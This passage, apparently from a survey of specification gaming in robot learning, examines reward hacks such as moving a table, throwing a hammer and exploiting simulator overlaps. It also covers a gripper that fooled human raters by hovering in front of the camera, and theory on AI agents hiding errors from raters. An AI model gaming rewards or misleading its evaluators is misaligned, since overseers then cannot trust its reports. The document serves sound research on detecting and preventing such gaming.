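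The training data included 100 demonstrations by three people, who all stacked the blocks, but this did not prevent the shortcut. The way R2D3 uses demonstrations helps explain why. In the settings that worked best on this task, only about one in 256 training samples came from a demonstration, and the rest came from the character's own attempts. On other tasks, Gulcehre and colleagues found that the demonstrations mainly steer the character toward the relevant objects early in training. A version without demonstrations never earned a reward on any task. The demonstrations probably led the character to bring blocks to the sensor, where it could come across the bug.

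This case is much stronger than either of the table stories because Gulcehre and colleagues observed the behavior themselves, identified the bug as its cause, fixed it, and checked that the learner could then learn to stack properly. Its main limitation is the number of runs. Of five training runs that differed only in their random starting settings, one learned to earn the reward on the original task and the other four did not improve. They do not report how many runs succeeded after the repair. Their main text also does not list this task among the four on which R2D3 beat the human demonstrators on average, but the appendix does.

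The false assumption in the table cases was that an object would not move, while here it was that the sensor would be active only during contact. The reward was fine, since the character did reach the apple. Stacking was only a means of reaching it, and the bug made stacking unnecessary.

### Anchoring, penalties and better success tests

The simplest fix for both tables is to anchor them. In a simulator, the designer can make the table a fixed part of the room without changing the reward. But an arm trained against an immovable table can learn to lean hard on it, and a real table might slide when the policy moves to a real robot. To prevent this, the designer can bolt the real table down, or give the simulated one a realistic weight and discourage the arm from pushing it.

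A penalty for moving the table can discourage this shortcut, but its size matters. Suppose that in FetchPush a proper push gets the block to the target after 20 steps, for a total reward of −20, while moving the table takes 10 steps, for −10. A single penalty of 15 for moving the table lowers the shortcut's total to −25, which makes pushing the better strategy. But an arm that hasn't yet learned to push earns −50, so moving the table is still a large improvement for it. Training could settle on the shortcut, as it did with the flipped brick. A penalty above 40 would make the shortcut worse than failing, but it would also punish every accidental knock, and the arm might learn to avoid the table. Making the penalty grow with the distance the table moves reduces that problem.

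Hindsight experience replay recalculates the reward after it replaces the target. If it recalculates only the distance, the relabeled rollout loses the penalty for moving the table, so the code has to record how far the table moved and subtract the penalty again.

For pushing tasks, a designer can also change the success test to check the block's position on the table, $u$, instead of its position in the room. The arm then can't succeed by moving the table with the block on it. But $u$ also changes if the table slides under the block while the block stays still, as when someone pulls a tablecloth out from under a glass. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, the table would have to accelerate at more than about 4.9 m/s² to slip under the block, which a given simulated arm may or may not be able to achieve. Requiring the table to have moved less than, say, a centimeter rules out this shortcut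 too.

The pushing task in ManiSkill, a more recent library of simulated robot tasks, counts a rollout as a success when the cube is within 10 cm of the target horizontally and still on the table (*Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.push_cube*). The second condition rules out a cube pushed over the edge. A cube that rode to the target on a moving table would meet both conditions, so the test still depends on the table staying put.

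The designer can make any of these repairs only after thinking of the table. Because a simulator holds the position of every object, it also lets the designer look for movements that no one expected. After training, the designer can list how far each object moved in the successful rollouts and check anything that was supposed to stay still. In FetchPush, this list would have shown that the table had moved 16 cm, even though the success rate did not reflect it. A real laboratory has no such record unless someone puts a tracking marker on the table, and few people would think to mark a table they expect to stay still.

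## Arms that used their own body, a wall or a physics error

The arm that moved the table got the block to the target, but nobody who wants a block pushed would accept the result. Other unexpected methods are harder to judge. Robots have driven in nails and picked up objects with movements their designers never planned, and researchers have reported some of these movements as faults and others as achievements. Whether a method is acceptable depends on whether it would work on a real robot and whether it meets the designer's unwritten requirements, and a method can do either without the other.

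### The hand that threw the hammer

Irpan's essay includes a secondhand story from a researcher's talk about a simulated robot hand that was supposed to pick up a hammer and drive in a nail. The reward was the distance the nail had moved into its hole, and the hand punched the nail in without using the hammer. After the researcher added a reward for picking up the hammer and retrained the hand, it picked up the hammer and threw it at the nail.

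Irpan doesn't name the researcher, say how large the rewards were, or say whether the thrown hammer drove the nail in. But both behaviors follow from the rewards he describes. A reward for the nail's depth doesn't depend on what pushes the nail. And if the second reward was given only once, for picking up the hammer, the hand had already received it before the throw. With a steady reward for holding the hammer, the hand would have lost reward by throwing it, although in the Lego task a reward of that kind kept the arm from putting the brick down.

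The punch would probably fail on a real robot. A 0.5 kg hammer hitting a nail at 5 m/s carries 6.25 joules. If the nail stops it within 5 mm, the average force is 1,250 newtons, roughly the weight of a 127 kg person. A steel hammer head can withstand that force, but robot fingers probably cannot. A typical simulated hand cannot break, and the simulated nail may also have been easier to push than a real one. If it slid as easily as a drawing pin, which a person pushes in with a thumb, punching it would be a sensible solution.

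Throwing the hammer has a better chance of working, since a hammer moving at 5 m/s carries the same energy whether or not a hand is holding it. But someone who asks for a nail to be hammered in also expects the hammer to stay in the hand, so that the hand can strike again and nobody nearby gets hurt. The researcher's added reward addressed the omission that the first training run had exposed, but not this one.

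### A disabled gripper that still grasped

The next case comes from Ecarlat and colleagues' 2015 paper *Learning a high diversity of object manipulations through an evolutionary-based babbling*. Lehman and colleagues (2018) retell it in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of anecdotes from researchers who use evolutionary search.

Ecarlat and colleagues wanted a large set of controllers that would move a small box to as many different places on a table as possible. They used MAP-Elites, a search method that Mouret and Clune (2015) describe in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. The method divides the possible outcomes into cells, which here would correspond to places where the box can end up. It runs random controllers and stores each one in the cell that matches its outcome. It then repeatedly copies a stored controller, changes the copy slightly, runs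 it, and keeps it if its cell is empty or holds a worse controller. With a working gripper, the arm learned to push the box around, grasp it, and launch it into a basket.

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers disabled the gripper so it could not open or close. They expected the arm only to push the box clumsily, but the search found a way to grasp it. The arm pushed the box toward its base, moved the closed gripper closer to the base, and then swept the gripper quickly across the table. The impact with the box forced the fingers open, and the box lodged between them. The arm could then carry the box to a wide range of positions.

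MAP-Elites is well suited to finding such a trick because it keeps any controller that puts the box somewhere new, however the controller moves it. Once one controller had forced the fingers open, small changes to the rest of its movement would have put the box in other places and filled many more cells.

Lehman and colleagues report no trial on a physical arm, where the result would depend on how the gripper was disabled. If its motor had lost power, a hard knock might open the fingers, and friction in the mechanism might then hold the box. If the fingers had jammed, the same knock might break them. The experimenters wanted an arm that could not grasp, but they had only removed its ability to command the fingers. Making the fingers one rigid piece in the simulator would have prevented grasping.

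The forced grasp would be useful to an engineer preparing an arm for a gripper failure. Lehman and colleagues also describe a six-legged robot that Cully and colleagues (2015) prepared for damage by using MAP-Elites to collect many ways of walking. MAP-Elites sorted these gaits into cells by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and the team assumed that the cell for no foot contact would stay empty. The search filled it with a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues count this as a legitimate solution, but they put the forced grasp in a section on exploited bugs. Both movements got around a restriction by using the robot's body in an unexpected way, but walking on elbows gave Cully's team another usable gait, while the forced grasp defeated the purpose of disabling the gripper.

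In a third example from the collection, Moriarty and Miikkulainen (1996) were evolving neural networks to move a simulated arm, OSCAR-6, to a point in midair. After a change to the simulator, evolution took five times as long. When they watched the arm, they found that its main motor had been unintentionally disabled, so it could not turn directly toward distant targets. Instead, it slowly turned its elbow away from the target and then whipped it back, and the inertia turned the whole robot. It repeated this until it reached the target.

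Some real devices move in a similar way, using friction to hold still during the slow part of a cycle and slipping during the fast part. The method broke no requirement, since nobody had asked for the motor to be off. The fault was in the simulator. The arm's success at reaching the target partly hid the fault, but the slow training revealed it.

### A policy that pushed a box against a wall

Some research deliberately trains robots to use their surroundings. Roboticists call a skill extrinsic dexterity when a simple hand gets help from gravity or from contact with a table or wall. In *Learning to Grasp the Ungraspable with Emergent Extrinsic Dexterity*, Zhou and Held (2022) trained an arm with a two-fingered gripper to pick up a large flat box lying in a bin. The box is too wide to grasp from above, so the gripper has to hold it by its edge, with one finger above and one below. The surface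 under the box blocks the lower finger.

The desired grasp is a gripper position fixed relative to the box, so it moves when the box moves. Zhou and Held's reward amounts to a penalty at every step:

$$\alpha_1\,\Delta T+\alpha_2\,\Delta\theta+\beta\sum_{i=1}^{6}h_i.$$

Here $\Delta T$ and $\Delta\theta$ are the gripper's distance and angle from the desired grasp. Each $h_i$ is the depth below the tabletop of one of six marker points on an imaginary gripper in the desired position, or zero if the marker is above the table. The weights are 50, 2 and 200.

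As a rough example, suppose distances are in meters, the real gripper is at the right angle but 5 cm from the desired grasp, and three markers are each 2 cm below the tabletop. The distance penalty is 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 per step, and the marker penalty is 200 × 0.06 = 12. Moving the gripper closer can remove at most 2.5. To remove the rest, the arm has to tilt the box until the desired grasp clears the table.

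The formula has no term for a wall. Zhou and Held put the box in a bin instead of on an open table, and gave the arm enough room to push the box against the sides. Usually, the gripper presses its upper finger against the side of the box and pushes it into the wall until it tips up. The gripper then lets the box drop onto its lower finger and adjusts its position. Another successful strategy is to stand the box on its side first. The policy was succeeding in every simulated test within 4,000 rollouts of 20 seconds each. Without the walls, the success rate was 0%, and the policies pushed the box off the table.

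In simulation, a rollout counted as a success if the gripper ended within 3 cm and 10 degrees of the desired grasp. This was a proxy for grasping, since the gripper didn't close. Zhou and Held checked it by having a trained policy close the gripper and lift the object after each successful rollout, which worked every time. On the real arm, they used the lift as the test.

Zhou and Held ran their policies on the real arm without further training, in ten test cases that varied the object's size, weight, surface and shape, with ten attempts at each. The best policy succeeded in 78% of attempts, compared with 33% for a policy trained under one fixed set of conditions. The best policy was trained with automatic domain randomization, which varies the simulated conditions and widens their range as the policy improves. These conditions included the box's size, density and friction, as well as the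 settings of the arm's controller. Although all the training objects were boxes, the best policy succeeded in 24 of 30 attempts across three test cases with containers of other shapes, including a bottle.

The wall push therefore works on hardware, and it breaks no requirement because the designers built the scene for it. If they had wanted the box kept away from the walls, for example because it held something fragile, the same policy with the same 78% success rate would have been specification gaming.

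### Simulated parts that overlap

A wall is useful to a policy because it resists being pushed, but a simulator may calculate that resistance incorrectly.

A physics simulator advances time in short steps. At each step it moves every object, checks which ones touch or overlap, and calculates forces to push them apart. Nothing stops an object between checks. In *IndustReal*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023) simulated an arm putting pegs into holes, with 120 physics steps per second. A peg moving at 10 cm per second travels about 0.8 mm per step, but the gap between peg and hole was only 0.5 to 0.6 mm, so the peg can be inside the wall of the hole before the simulator calculates any force against it. Tang and colleagues call such overlap, or interpenetration, unavoidable in simulations with many contacts, especially when they have to run in real time.

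A policy can benefit from overlap by moving a part through solid material. A peg 1 mm off center might slip through the rim and end up in the hole, where a position test would count it as inserted. A policy can also benefit from the force that pushes overlapping parts apart. Suppose the simulator treats contact as a spring with a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per meter. If a part jumps 5 mm into the floor between two contact checks, the spring stores ½ × 10,000 × 0.005² = 0.125 joules of energy that nothing supplied, enough to throw a 100-gram part about 13 cm into the air.

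Lehman and colleagues describe a case of this kind in simulated soft creatures rather than arms. To save computing time, Cheney and colleagues' simulator used longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. Evolution produced creatures with only a few cells, and their lowest cells sank into the ground between time steps. The force pushing them back out made the creatures vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. The researchers raised the minimum size, increased the damping at the ground and changed the rule for choosing the time step.

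Learned simulators have a similar weakness. *Specification Gaming Examples* describes a case, credited to Mishra and colleagues (2017), in which planners used a learned model to predict the results of their actions. The planners tended to favor plans that ran through the parts of the environment the model predicted worst.

Tang and colleagues tried to keep their arm from learning to use overlaps by checking every training rollout for them. Their code picks 1,000 points on or inside the peg, finds those that lie within the solid part of the socket, and records the greatest depth $d$ reached during the rollout. If $d$ is more than 1 mm, training ignores the rollout's reward. Otherwise it multiplies the total reward by

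$$1-\tanh(d/\epsilon_d),$$

where $\epsilon_d$ is a constant that sets how quickly the weight falls. If $\epsilon_d$ were 1 mm, a rollout with a 0.1 mm overlap would keep 90% of its reward, one with 0.5 mm would keep 54%, and one with 0.9 mm would keep 28%.

This kind of discount works only when the total reward is positive. In FetchPush, every total is between −50 and 0, so an overlap that multiplied a total of −30 by 0.28 would improve it to −8.4. Tang and colleagues' main reward is the negative logarithm of the peg's average distance from its goal, which is positive when the distance is a small fraction of a unit.

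They compared four versions of training: no correction, ignoring deep overlaps only, discounting only, and both together. They ran each version through 5,000 simulated trials. Because a policy could also succeed through an overlap, they counted successes under several limits, from accepting only trials with less than 0.5 mm of overlap to accepting all trials. With both corrections, the success rate was between 84.9% and 87.6% under every limit. The other three versions stayed below 40% under both the strictest and the loosest limit.

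These numbers show that the correction helped the arm learn, but not that the uncorrected policy was passing pegs through walls. If it had been, its success rate should have been high when all trials counted and much lower under the strict limit. It was low in both cases. More likely, unreliable contacts made the reward a poor guide during training. It is unclear why each half of the correction did so badly alone. Part of the reason may be that ignoring a rollout removes the reward for a deep overlap but doesn't make the policy avoid one.

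The finished policies, with no further training, fully inserted the part in 100 of 120 attempts on a real arm. The parts were pegs, gears and electrical plugs, and the policies had never trained on the plugs. For pegs alone the rate was 76.7%, compared with 88.6% in simulation. A policy that depended on moving pegs through solid material could not have inserted real ones. But Tang and colleagues give real-arm insertion results only for the finished policies, which doesn't isolate the effect of the correction.

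### What a trial on hardware can settle

A policy can fail on a real robot without having relied on a physics error. Zhou and Held's fixed-condition policy had a success rate of 100% in simulation and 33% on the real arm, yet it used much the same movements as the policy that reached 78%. Its method worked but was too sensitive to friction, weight and shape. Tang and colleagues' policies at first stopped short of their targets on the real arm, mainly because of friction and imperfect gravity compensation. The team fixed this with one or two lines of code that let small corrections add up over a rollout.

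How a trial fails is more informative. When Tang and colleagues' arm failed to insert a part, the part had almost always slipped in the gripper or wedged in the hole, which also happens when people assemble things by hand. A policy that relied on simulated parts overlapping would instead press the peg against the rim where the simulated peg had gone through.

Researchers can often test for such dependence before using a real robot by replaying the policy in a simulator with shorter time steps. A method that relies on objects overlapping between collision checks should work less well when the checks are closer together. Before training, Zhou and Held halved the time step of their simulator, MuJoCo, to 1 millisecond because its default settings sometimes produced unrealistic contacts. They also had it do extra calculations to reduce false slipping.

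A successful trial can also mislead if it uses only one machine under one set of conditions. Lehman and colleagues describe how Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit directly on a reconfigurable chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations the circuit worked perfectly, but only at the temperature of the laboratory, and it relied on manufacturing quirks of that particular chip. Removing parts disconnected from the main circuit made it perform worse. The solution was useless elsewhere even though it had evolved on real hardware, with no simulator to exploit. For the same reason, Zhou and Held's ten test cases are better evidence than a hundred attempts with the same box would have been.

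However, testing on hardware does not by itself reveal a requirement that nobody wrote down. A robot that throws its hammer might drive a real nail on every attempt. Someone has to watch the robot, notice what is unacceptable, and add the missing requirement to the reward, the success test or the robot itself. Zhou and Held changed the robot to keep the gripper from smashing into the box or the bin. They used a controller that yields when the gripper meets resistance, which limits the force it can apply whatever the policy commands. When they made the controller stiffer in simulation, the policy also succeeded less often.

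## The gripper that stood between the camera and the object

In the cases so far, the evaluator was code with access to the exact positions in the simulator. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots without a reward formula. Instead, people watched pairs of short video clips and picked the better clip in each pair. One robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its gripper between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp to the people watching.

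### Learning a reward from choices between clips

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), raters judged less than 1% of the robot's experience, and a reward model trained on their judgments scored the rest.

Three processes run side by side:

1. The policy controls the robot, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the reward that the model predicts.
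2. The software cuts pairs of clips out of the rollouts and shows them to a rater, who picks the better clip.
3. A training routine adjusts the reward model to fit all the choices collected so far.

In the robot tasks, each clip lasts 1.5 seconds. Raters can also answer "tie", which counts as half a vote for each clip, or "can't tell", which removes the pair from the data. The written instructions ask raters to judge only what they see happen in the clip.

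Since raters never give a number, the method has to work back from choices to rewards. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by comparing them in pairs:

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2]=\frac{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)+\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^2_t,a^2_t)}.$$

The left side is the predicted probability that the rater prefers clip $\sigma^1$ to clip $\sigma^2$. On the right, $\hat r$ is the model's reward for one step, given observation $o_t$ and action $a_t$, and each sum runs over a whole clip. If the first clip's total is 2 and the second's is 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that the rater picks the first clip. Equal totals give 50%. The probability depends only on the difference between the totals, as with chess ratings.

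Fitting the model means choosing $\hat r$ to make the following loss as small as possible:

$$-\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\mu)}\Big(\mu(1)\log\hat P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]+\mu(2)\log\hat P[\sigma^2\succ\sigma^1]\Big).$$

Here $\mu$ is 1 for the clip the rater chose and 0 for the other, or ½ for each after a tie. The loss is large when the model gave a low probability to the clip the rater chose.

With about 700 choices from raters per task, the method performed nearly as well as training on the true reward in eight simulated robot tasks. Raters took 3 to 5 seconds to judge an average pair. Christiano and colleagues did one training run per task with real raters and averaged the other curves over five runs.

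### The grasping robot

The grasping case comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the same research that mostly covers the method's successes. A simulated robot learned to backflip from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour. The team also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, but the resulting backflip looked less elegant.

OpenAI warns that the method depends on the raters' sense of what correct behavior looks like, and that it sometimes produces policies that "trick the evaluators". In its example, a robot placed its manipulator between the camera and the object "so that it only appeared to be grasping it". The team added thick white lines to the scene to help the raters judge depth.

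The whole account is two sentences and a short animation. OpenAI doesn't report how many people rated the clips, or whether they were contractors or the researchers themselves, though both groups rated clips in the paper's experiments. It also doesn't report how many comparisons the robot trained on, how often the false grasp appeared, or whether it appeared in more than one training run.

OpenAI also reports having "addressed this particular problem", but not how often the robot grasped the object afterwards. The animation of the false grasp already shows the white lines, so either the team replayed the old behavior in the new scene, or the robot was still hovering after the lines were added.

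Christiano and colleagues' paper does not mention the case, though Krakovna and colleagues give the paper as the source. Its robot tasks are walking, running, swimming, balancing poles and moving a dot toward a target with a simple arm, and none involves grasping. The case still has better support than the hammer or the falling table, because the people who trained the robot reported and showed the behavior themselves. Its support is weaker than that for Wall Sensor Stack, where the researchers checked that their repair worked.

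### Distance in a single camera image

A camera records the direction of each point it sees but not its distance. In a simple camera model, an object of width $W$ at distance $Z$ has the width

$$w=f\,\frac{W}{Z}$$

in the image, where $f$ is a constant of the camera. Take $f=500$ pixels. A gripper 10 cm wide, half a meter from the camera, is then 500 × 0.1 / 0.5 = 100 pixels wide. An object 20 cm wide at 1 meter is also 500 × 0.2 / 1 = 100 pixels wide. The gripper can therefore cover the object completely from half a meter away.

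A careful rater might notice that such a gripper looks twice as large as it should, but the gap between gripper and object can be much smaller. When the gripper is 5 cm in front of the object, 0.95 meters from the camera, its image is 52.6 pixels wide, compared with 50 pixels at the object's distance. Few people would see a difference of less than 3 pixels in a 1.5-second clip. A second camera, 1 meter to the side, would show the 5 cm gap as 25 pixels.

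The rater also cannot use overlap to tell whether the gripper is holding the object. Overlap shows that the gripper is in front, but a gripper holding the object also hides part of it. The fingertips, where contact would occur, may be out of sight in both cases.

The white lines add information about depth, but lines drawn on a table would help only partly, because they show how far away something is when it rests on the table, not when it hovers as a gripper does. Movement is a better clue, since an object in a firm grip rises with the gripper. The rater can see this only if the arm lifts during the 1.5-second clip.

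### Two clips that look alike

Suppose raters compare clips of a real grasp, a gripper hovering in front of the object, and a gripper far away from it. They prefer the grasp to the distant gripper in 90% of comparisons, and the hover to the distant gripper just as often. They can't tell the grasp from the hover, so they choose each half the time or answer "tie".

The model fits these choices best when the far-away clip has a total of 0 and the other two have the same total, ln 9 ≈ 2.2. With any other values, the model would predict a preference that the raters don't have. For example, if the real grasp's total were one point higher, the model would predict that raters choose it 73% of the time. Over many evenly split choices, the loss per comparison would rise from 0.69 to 0.81.

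Two behaviors now earn the same reward, and hovering is much easier than grasping. Hovering only requires moving the gripper to a region of space, whereas grasping requires aligning the fingers, closing them with the right force and holding on. If the arm succeeds in 5% of its attempts to grasp and 60% of its attempts to hover, trying to grasp earns 0.11 on average and trying to hover earns 1.32. The gap narrows as the arm gets better at grasping but never reverses. Even an arm that grasps successfully 95% of the time earns less than it would by hovering successfully every time.

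The same arithmetic shows how much a repair has to achieve. The table assumes that the hover always works, a failed grasp earns 0, and a real grasp still earns a total of 2.2.

| Raters choose the real grasp over the hover | Total for the hover | Grasp success rate at which grasping earns more |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.2 | never |
| 60% | 1.8 | above 82% |
| 75% | 1.1 | above 50% |
| 90% | 0 | any |

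If raters spotted the difference only sometimes, real grasping would therefore become the best policy, but the arm might not learn it. An arm that grasps in 5% of its tries would still get more reward by hovering unless raters chose the real grasp about 89% of the time. OpenAI doesn't report how much the white lines helped, which matters because a small improvement in the raters' judgment might have been enough for a skilled arm but not for a beginner.

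Christiano and colleagues built in several protections against bad feedback, but none of them addresses the consistent error that a blocked view produces. They assume that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which accounts only for random slips.

They also keep collecting raters' choices throughout training. When they collected them only at the start, a policy for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. Fresh choices correct this mistake because raters can see that nobody is scoring. But raters shown more clips of the hovering gripper from the same angle would keep making the same judgments.

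The third protection is the choice of clips. The reward model averages three networks, and the software sends raters the pairs on which the networks disagree most, so raters spend their time on uncertain cases. But if raters have consistently accepted the hover, all three networks will tend to score it highly, so the pairs that most need a second look are less likely to reach a rater.

Later tests of such methods have mostly left this kind of error out. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark with simulated raters that have various human weaknesses. Some choose partly at random, flip 10% of their answers, or give more weight to the end of a clip. Others skip pairs in which neither clip is any good, or call close pairs equal. Random choices and flipped answers often hurt training badly, while skipping and ties did not. But every simulated rater starts from the true reward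 of both clips, so none of them makes mistakes because of a blocked view.

### Whether the robot tricked anyone

As with the odd gripper pose in the earlier example, the policy can earn a high reward by hovering between the camera and the object without knowing that anyone is watching. In Christiano and colleagues' robot tasks, the policy and the reward model received quantities such as positions and velocities, and only the rater saw the video. If the grasping task had the same setup, the policy received no images. The space between the camera and the object was just a region where the predicted reward was high.

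The reward model probably had enough information to tell a hover from a grasp, since the positions of the hand and the object differ between the two, but it learned from choices that did not distinguish them.

Researchers could test whether the policy took account of what the raters could see by moving the camera to the other side of the table after training, without collecting new choices. A policy that did so would move its gripper to block the new view. If the policy had only learned to go to a certain place, it would keep going there, and the new camera would show the gap between the gripper and the object. OpenAI reports no such test, and it would be surprising if a 2017 policy had passed it.

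Descriptions of the case differ mainly in whether they say the robot deceived anyone. OpenAI writes that policies "trick" evaluators, and Krakovna and colleagues write that the robot "learned to fool" the human evaluator by hovering. Both verbs suggest that the robot had a plan. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, write that the evaluators sometimes mistakenly believed the hand was grasping a ball when it was only in front of it, without making any claim about the robot's intentions.

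"Pretend" would make the strongest claim about the robot, because someone who pretends to grasp knows that they are not grasping. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for language-model agents that appear to complete a task while concealing what they did. Whether or not the word suits those agents, nothing in the published account of the robot supports using it here.

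### A theory of raters with a partial view

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyze training on human choices when the raters see only part of what happened. They mention the robot hand as an earlier example. They give each rollout two values. $G$ is the reward it deserves, and $G_{\text{obs}}$ is the reward a rater expects it to deserve, given what she saw and what she believes about the rest. The averages of these values over a policy's rollouts are $J$ and $J_{\text{obs}}$. Lang and colleagues show that, with unlimited comparisons and no randomness in what the rater sees, the usual training favors the policy with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$.

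They then split the rater's error in two. The overestimation error of a rollout is $G_{\text{obs}}-G$ when this is positive, and 0 otherwise. The underestimation error is $G-G_{\text{obs}}$ when that is positive, and 0 otherwise. Two kinds of bad outcome follow, each defined by comparison with a reference policy, here the truly best one:

- Deceptive inflation means that raters overestimate the policy more than the reference policy, on average, and that it looks better to them ($J_{\text{obs}}$ is higher).
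- Overjustification means that raters underestimate the policy less than the reference policy, on average, but that it is really worse ($J$ is lower).

Neither definition mentions intent. Lang and colleagues base their idea of deception on a philosophical definition, "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of something other than the truth, and note that other researchers add a condition about intent.

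The main theorem is that if the policy that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best, then the policy that looks best must show at least one of these two faults. For any policy, the average overestimation minus the average underestimation equals $J_{\text{obs}}-J$. The policy that looks best has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly best one, so this difference is larger for it. It must therefore have more overestimation or less underestimation than the truly best policy, and either of these, together with the differences in $J$ and $J_{\text{obs}}$, satisfies one of the definitions.

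Lang and colleagues' example uses a software assistant instead of a robot. The assistant installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics cards. It can run the second installation openly or with an option that suppresses error messages. The rater sees only the log. The driver earns 1 point and a working CUDA earns another 10. A failure that appears in the log loses 5 points, and in this version a hidden failure loses 6. If the log ends after the driver, the rater can't tell whether the assistant stopped there or hid a failure.

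Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, and the rater thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure when the log ends early. She then values such a log at −2, the average of 1 and −5. The first two columns of numbers below show this case. In the last two, CUDA works only 10% of the time, and the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure at 90%.

| Policy | True value (50%, 50%) | Value to the rater | True value (10%, 90%) | Value to the rater |
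|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install the driver and stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA openly | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA, hiding errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case the open installation is best, but training selects the policy that hides errors because it looks better. The rater overestimates this policy by 1.5 on average, which makes it deceptive inflation. In the second case the assistant should stop after the driver. But a suspicious rater dislikes a log that ends early, so training selects an open installation that will probably fail. This is overjustification, since the assistant accepts a worse result to avoid looking as if it had hidden something. Lang and colleagues also ran both cases with a simulated rater, and training selected the same policies.

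The second case suggests a drawback to making raters more suspicious. In the first case, hiding errors would stop helping if the rater's suspicion rose above 5/6, or about 83%. Telling the robot's raters to distrust any grasp they couldn't see clearly would work in the same way. But it would also lower the scores of real grasps seen from a bad angle, and an arm might then learn to waste time turning every object toward the camera.

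Suppose a real grasp is worth 1, a hover is worth 0, and raters believe with probability $q$ that an ambiguous clip shows a real grasp. Clips of a real grasp and of a hover then both look worth $q$. An arm that always hovers scores $q$, and an arm that really grasps in 95% of its tries scores $0.95q$. The hover is deceptive inflation because raters overestimate it by $q$ and it scores higher. If $q$ is less than 1, the hover also fits the definition of overjustification, because an arm that never grasps has no real grasps for raters to underestimate. The definition is therefore broader than its name suggests.

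Correcting the reward model cannot always fix this. Lang and colleagues gave the training software an exact model of what raters believe. In three of four small experiments, it then found the best policy where ordinary training had failed. In the fourth it did not, because the raters' choices were compatible with more than one reward. The same ambiguity arises with the robot hand if a grasp and a hover always look identical. With $q=0.5$, the raters' choices depend only on the average value of the two, so a reward of 1 for hovering and 0 for grasping would explain them just as well as the reverse. Telling these rewards apart requires a view in which grasping and hovering look different.

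Lang and colleagues show that a perfectly rational rater who knew exactly how a policy behaves would make no error on average, even without seeing anything. They call this case unrealistic, but it suggests that telling raters the robot has been hovering might help a little. OpenAI's account doesn't mention this measure, which would at least lead raters to look for false grasps.

### Extensions since 2025

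Lang and colleagues describe a rater's belief as a probability for every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré consider this unrealistic for people and propose a simpler description, in which a rater believes to some degree that each of a few features is present, such as the ball being in the hand. Given a rater's belief that the ball was in the hand, the software could credit her approval to grasping instead of to the hovering that actually took place. This requires knowing the belief, which Lang and Forré suggest large pre-trained models might help to estimate. Their work is theoretical, and they test nothing on raters or robots.

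*RLHS* (2025) argues that raters can also misjudge behavior because they can't predict its consequences. A rater might see a grasp clearly and still not know whether the object will slip a second later. On this view, a second camera removes only one source of error, and the rater may also need to see what happens next.

Li and colleagues use a second model to monitor language-model agents, rewarding it for exposing deception in the full record of what the agent did. A simulator can provide such a record for a robot, but its software could also check the grasp directly. With a real arm, the full record isn't available unless more sensors collect it.

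### What raters see in current robot learning

In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) show raters two complete rollouts rather than short clips, partly because two short clips can come from different stages of a task, which makes them hard to compare. Complete rollouts also make a false grasp easier to notice in tasks where the robot has to move an object. Their robots put a cube in a bowl, fold shorts, put toast on a plate and set a table. If the gripper only hovered near the cube, raters would see that the cube never reached the bowl.

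They also have raters choose a winner on each of several criteria instead of one overall winner. Raters name the criteria in their own words, such as speed, safety or quality of placement. The reward model is still a Bradley-Terry model, but it takes the name of the criterion as an additional input. It scores each moment of a rollout from everything recorded up to then. The policy receives a separate score for each criterion instead of a weighted sum, partly because, as Torne and colleagues argue, a single combined number is easier to exploit.

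Across four real and two simulated tasks, the method improved on training with sparse rewards and with single overall preferences by 38 percentage points. The result supports asking more detailed questions in general, but it isn't a test of false grasps. If raters had been treating closeness to the object as a sign of success, separate criteria would help with a hovering gripper, because raters would judge "near the object" and "holding the object" separately. If the camera can't show whether the fingers are touching the object, raters still can't reliably judge whether the gripper is holding it.

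Complete rollouts also take raters longer to judge. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame. Collecting comparisons takes much longer on real robots, because the arm has to perform every rollout in real time. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that collecting 200 rankings for one task took about a day. At 3 to 5 seconds per pair, Christiano and colleagues' contractors in 2017 would have judged that many in 10 to 17 minutes.

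Wu and colleagues therefore use far fewer human judgments. They use 20 rankings of real rollouts to adapt a vision model to what the person cares about, such as picking up a bag of chips by its edges without squeezing the middle, and build a visual reward from that model. The reward then ranks many more rollouts automatically, and the policy trains on those rankings. This method needed a fifth as many human judgments, but it gives each one more influence. If a rater had mistaken a hovering gripper for a grasp in a few of the 20 rankings, the automatic rankings could repeat the mistake across the rest of the training data, without anyone watching those rollouts.

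## Scripted success checks on real grasping robots

The large grasping projects of 2015 to 2018 used short programs to check each attempt from the robot's own sensors, because human raters cannot keep up with arms that practice day and night. *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) trained a grasping policy on 580,000 attempts by real arms. At three seconds per attempt, a person would have needed about 480 hours to judge them.

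### What a real arm can measure

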